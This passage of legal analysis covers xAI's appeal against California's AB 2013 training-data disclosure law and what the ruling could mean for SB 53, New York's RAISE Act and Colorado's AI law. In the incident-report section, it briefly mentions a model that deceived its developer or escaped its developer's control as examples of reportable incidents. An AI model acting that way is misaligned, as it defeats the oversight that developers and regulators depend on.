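California can offer a better reading of the order, in which Bernal's view that some customers could use the information was a finding that the law advances a substantial interest. On that reading, the state had already met much of its burden, and his remarks about what litigation might reveal were a reminder that a preliminary ruling is not final. But he never said that the fit between the law and its purpose was reasonable.

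xAI could also benefit from an easier route to an injunction. Since *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the Ninth Circuit has allowed one when a challenger raises only "serious questions" about the merits, as long as the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other requirements. In the soda case, the court treated serious First Amendment questions as enough to tip that balance. A "distinct possibility of prevailing" sounds much like a serious question. In its motion, however, xAI held itself to a higher standard, a substantial likelihood of success.

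### Where the burden could decide the case

If the panel applies Zauderer, who bears the burden of proof may make little difference on most topics. Bernal seemed inclined to think most of that test was satisfied, and he could reach that view from little more than the statute's text. California can point to the term "high-level", the general ranges the act allows for the number of data points, and xAI's own short posting, which xAI says gave nothing away. A court could hold that this carries the state's burden without deciding what xAI had proved.

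xAI would then need to put something on the other side. Only the company knows what a fuller summary would cost it, so Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology can fairly fault it for not explaining, even though California has the burden of proof. Lawyers distinguish between having to persuade the court in the end and having to produce some evidence so that there is a dispute to decide. A judge can leave the first task with the state and still expect xAI to describe, under seal if necessary, one dataset that it would be harmful to name.

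The burden of proof can matter more under Central Hudson, because neither side has much evidence about how customers use the summaries. The number of data points is an example. If xAI must show that this topic is unreasonable, it probably fails, since someone might conceivably want to know the number. If California must show that the topic directly advances its interest and is a reasonable fit for that interest, it has to explain what a customer would do with "trillions of tokens", which is not easy.

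The burden of proof also determines which side is hurt by the state's silence about how much detail the law requires. If California must prove that the duty is not unduly burdensome, the silence hurts California, because a judge who does not know how large the duty is can hardly find that the state has proved it small. Under Rawlinson's reported view, the silence would hurt xAI, which would have to prove how burdensome it would be to comply with a demand that nobody has spelled out.

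Forrest's question may therefore prove more important than Rawlinson's. If the state's lawyer gave a clear limit, for instance that a few paragraphs on the twelve topics are enough and that no developer has to name a confidential source, California would be much closer to meeting its burden. xAI would also get much of what it wants. Without such a limit, the panel would have to find one in the words "high-level summary" or decide the appeal without knowing how much the law requires.

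## What could the court decide, and what would it mean for other AI disclosure laws?

The panel can leave AB 2013 in force, block it for xAI, or send the case back to Judge Bernal with instructions. None of these would end the lawsuit, but the judges' reasoning could affect newer laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Complying with some of those laws takes much more judgement than listing data sources.

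### The possible rulings

California's best result is a published opinion affirming Judge Bernal under Zauderer. An appeals court may affirm for any reason the record supports, so the panel could do this even though Bernal chose a stricter test. That would leave little of the speech claim for trial beyond whether the state's demands had become unduly burdensome. The main new holding would be that Zauderer applies to a stand-alone page on a developer's website.

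The panel could instead affirm under Central Hudson, relying on *Stolfi* for the state's interest in informing customers. Because California has the burden of proof, the panel would have to find on the current record that the twelve topics fit that interest reasonably well. That finding would be provisional, so Bernal could still rule for xAI after a trial.

If the judges think California has not justified the law, they can reverse and order an injunction, which would free xAI from the law until the case ends. They can instead vacate Bernal's order and have him decide again with the burden on the state. That would leave AB 2013 in force while he reconsidered, and might let California add evidence. Either ruling would push other states to prepare a better record for their laws without limiting what they can require. California has already done some of this for SB 53, its 2025 law on the most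 powerful AI models, which includes legislative findings about the dangers of advanced AI. AB 2013 contains no statement of purpose.

To apply strict scrutiny, the panel would have to hold that the summaries are not commercial speech. *Stolfi* binds the panel, so it would have to reach that holding without rejecting *Stolfi*. It could treat the topics about purpose as calling for opinions, as in *X Corp.*, or decide that facts about datasets are too remote from any transaction. California would then probably lose, because an interest in better-informed chatbot customers is hard to call compelling.

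The court could also block the disclosure requirement for some topics and leave the rest, as it did with the emissions categories in *Sanchez*. The most likely candidates are the number of data points and the purpose of cleaning the data. California law would determine whether the other topics survive. The state's courts ask whether the invalid part can be separated grammatically and functionally, and whether the legislature would have wanted the remainder on its own. The topics are easy to separate because they are in a numbered list, and legislators who wanted twelve topics would very likely have preferred ten to none.

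An even narrower order might suit xAI almost as well. The court could forbid Bonta to penalise the company for withholding the names of confidential sources, without striking down any topic. Or the judges could interpret "high-level summary" as never requiring such names. California courts would not have to accept that interpretation, so the panel might instead ask the California Supreme Court what the phrase means, which would add a long delay.

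The panel may also wait for the Supreme Court to act on the drug manufacturers' petition, because an opinion that relied on *Stolfi* could quickly become obsolete.

### Whom an injunction would protect

The order that xAI requested is not expressly limited to xAI. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An injunction would therefore probably protect only xAI, since exempting xAI doesn't require exempting competitors such as OpenAI. xAI could then read its competitors' summaries without posting its own. Those competitors could cite the ruling in their own lawsuits, and Bonta might decide that enforcing the law against them was no longer worthwhile.

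An injunction might not stop everyone who could sue xAI. It would bind Bonta and people acting with him, but the Unfair Competition Law also allows suits by local prosecutors and by private individuals who have lost money through an unlawful business practice. A paying Grok customer might try such a suit. xAI would have a strong defence if the Ninth Circuit had found the disclosure law probably unconstitutional, but it would have to raise it in a separate case.

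However the panel rules on the speech claim, Judge Bernal would still have to decide xAI's requests for a declaration and a permanent injunction. He would most likely also have to decide the trade-secret and vagueness claims, for which xAI could offer the specifics that its complaint lacked.

### Why the reasoning could matter more than the result

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the judges in a brief that the court's reasoning, "not merely its result", will shape the constitutional rules for AI governance. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, joined that brief, and its summary, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), says the decision will be one of the first appellate rulings on a transparency law written specifically for AI. If the panel publishes its opinion, the legal holdings will bind later panels and every federal trial court in the circuit. An unpublished ruling would decide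 xAI's appeal without setting a binding precedent.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chances are "probably pretty low" but that a bad ruling could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also worries that if developers keep asking for preliminary injunctions, laws will pause and restart unpredictably while models become more capable. Such delays do harm even when the states eventually win, but without an injunction, a company that eventually wins cannot take back what it had to publish.

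The opposite fear is that California will win too broadly. Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" because it costs the government little and hides the cost to everyone else. A legislature can respond to public anger without banning anything, and companies must then pay lawyers to interpret a complicated form. Like xAI, he thinks that if Oregon's pricing law is valid, states can demand almost anything, especially from unpopular industries. *Sanchez* has since set some limits but does not address his point about hidden costs.

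Researchers at LawAI are less worried about AB 2013 than about the precedent it may set. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can lead to precedent that makes "better statutes harder to sustain". They advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements, tie disclosures to a product and how people use it, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They also mention the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission write national training-data rules. Like AB 2013, a federal disclosure law would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

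California could even win in a way that makes its other laws harder to defend. The panel could reasonably uphold AB 2013 because developers can comply by stating plain facts, without saying whether their data is biased or dangerous. A developer challenging SB 53 could then argue that SB 53 is different because it requires companies to say what they think is dangerous.

### Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

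SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its public duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

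A Ninth Circuit decision would bind courts hearing a challenge to SB 53. It would only be persuasive in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, and Illinois, which is in the Seventh. The Second Circuit has long applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising, but the Seventh Circuit rejected an Illinois law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). It thought that whether a game is sexually explicit is much more a matter of opinion than whether a product contains a certain chemical.

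The table uses SB 53 as the model, because the New York and Illinois laws resemble it.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who receives it | What the company must supply | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | The public | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses | Low |
| Safety framework | The public | How it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks | Moderate |
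| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | Its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | High |
| Incident report | A state agency | What happened, when, and why it counts as critical | Low to moderate |

Requiring developers to disclose the basic facts is at least as easy to defend as requiring disclosure on AB 2013's topics. A customer choosing a model may well want to know which languages it supports, and developers can answer without taking a position.

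#### The framework

A safety framework is harder to classify. California can say that it describes how a company handles its own product, and the court in *X Corp.* left open the possibility that a platform's existing policies are commercial speech. But the court also held, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that recording beliefs in a moderation policy "does not, by itself," make expression about those beliefs commercial. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it requires large developers to write a framework even if they have none.

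The subject matter helps California. A plan for protecting a model's weights from theft describes security practice, and few people would see it as a political opinion. A developer also chooses its own risk thresholds. The statute is more vulnerable where it requires a developer to explain which dangers it considers serious enough to plan for. It defines "catastrophic risk" to include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and whether AI is likely to cause one is contested. A developer that thinks such fears are exaggerated could argue that California is making it discuss the future in the state's terms.

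xAI has published a framework, and its lawsuit does not attack SB 53. But Sokhansanj warns that its theory of commercial speech, if accepted, would call into question both that law and the RAISE Act. A safety framework does not propose a sale any more than a summary of datasets does.

#### The risk assessment

The risk summaries are the most vulnerable to challenge because they combine facts with predictions. A developer that reports its model answered 60% of the questions on a virology test is stating a fact about its product. If it adds that the model does not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack, it is making a judgement about criminals, laboratories and the model's future users. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's climate-risk reports partly because they required that kind of speculation, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) it blocked the state's required assessments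 of online risks to children.

The connection to a purchase is also weaker than under AB 2013. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft letters has little commercial reason to know whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a power grid. A court following *Sanchez* could find that information too remote from the customer's transaction and apply strict scrutiny. California would have a much stronger interest, since preventing mass deaths is plainly compelling, but it would still have to show why a published summary is necessary when it could require the tests or have the results sent privately to experts. California could reduce the risk by requiring the test results and making the conclusions optional, but the summaries would then be less useful to readers who can't interpret a virology score.

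#### The incident report

Incident reports look more like the accident reports that governments already collect from airlines and employers. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, giving the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. Some incidents are easy to identify, such as a death caused by a model its developer could no longer control, but others require judgement, such as deciding whether a model that deceived its developer has materially increased catastrophic risk. The state can limit that burden by asking only for what the company observed.

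The state does not publish these individual reports, so a developer reveals less to its competitors than it would by posting them publicly. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they do post, which AB 2013 does not expressly allow, and calls such provisions a "safety valve". Confidentiality and redaction help the state more against a takings claim than against a speech claim, because a company can object to writing a report even if only one official reads it. In *NetChoice*, the court blocked the assessment requirement even though the assessments were confidential.

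xAI's attempt to distinguish *Stolfi*, by contrasting reports to an agency with statements to the public, would favour incident reports if the panel accepted it. Public frameworks would then be at greater risk. If the panel instead relies mainly on how useful the information is to customers, public postings will be easier to defend, and a confidential report will be an awkward fit because no customer sees it. Judges could avoid that odd result by treating incident reports as ordinary regulatory paperwork with its own, more lenient rule. Nothing in xAI's appeal requires them to decide that.

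The ruling would affect Illinois's audits less directly, because inspecting a company's records is mostly conduct rather than speech. A free-speech objection would have to target whatever the developer must say about the results.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI has already made a compelled-speech claim against a law that calls for judgements. On 9 April 2026 it sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, which regulates AI used for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that developers would have to tell the public, the attorney general and the businesses using their systems how they evaluate and reduce algorithmic discrimination. xAI argues that these disclosures are compelled speech. It also makes a separate claim that the law would force it to change what Grok produces.

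The disclosure claim against Colorado's law looks stronger than the one against AB 2013. A developer describing how it reduces discrimination has to decide what counts as discrimination, which is much closer to defining hate speech than to naming a data source. But Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, so even a complete win in California would not decide the case there.

The federal Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, its first court action to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado and xAI then agreed to a pause because legislators might amend or replace the law. A magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April without ruling on the free-speech claims, and National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) described the law as "effectively frozen" on 1 May. Under the order,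 xAI would have 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new statute to seek an injunction or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive.
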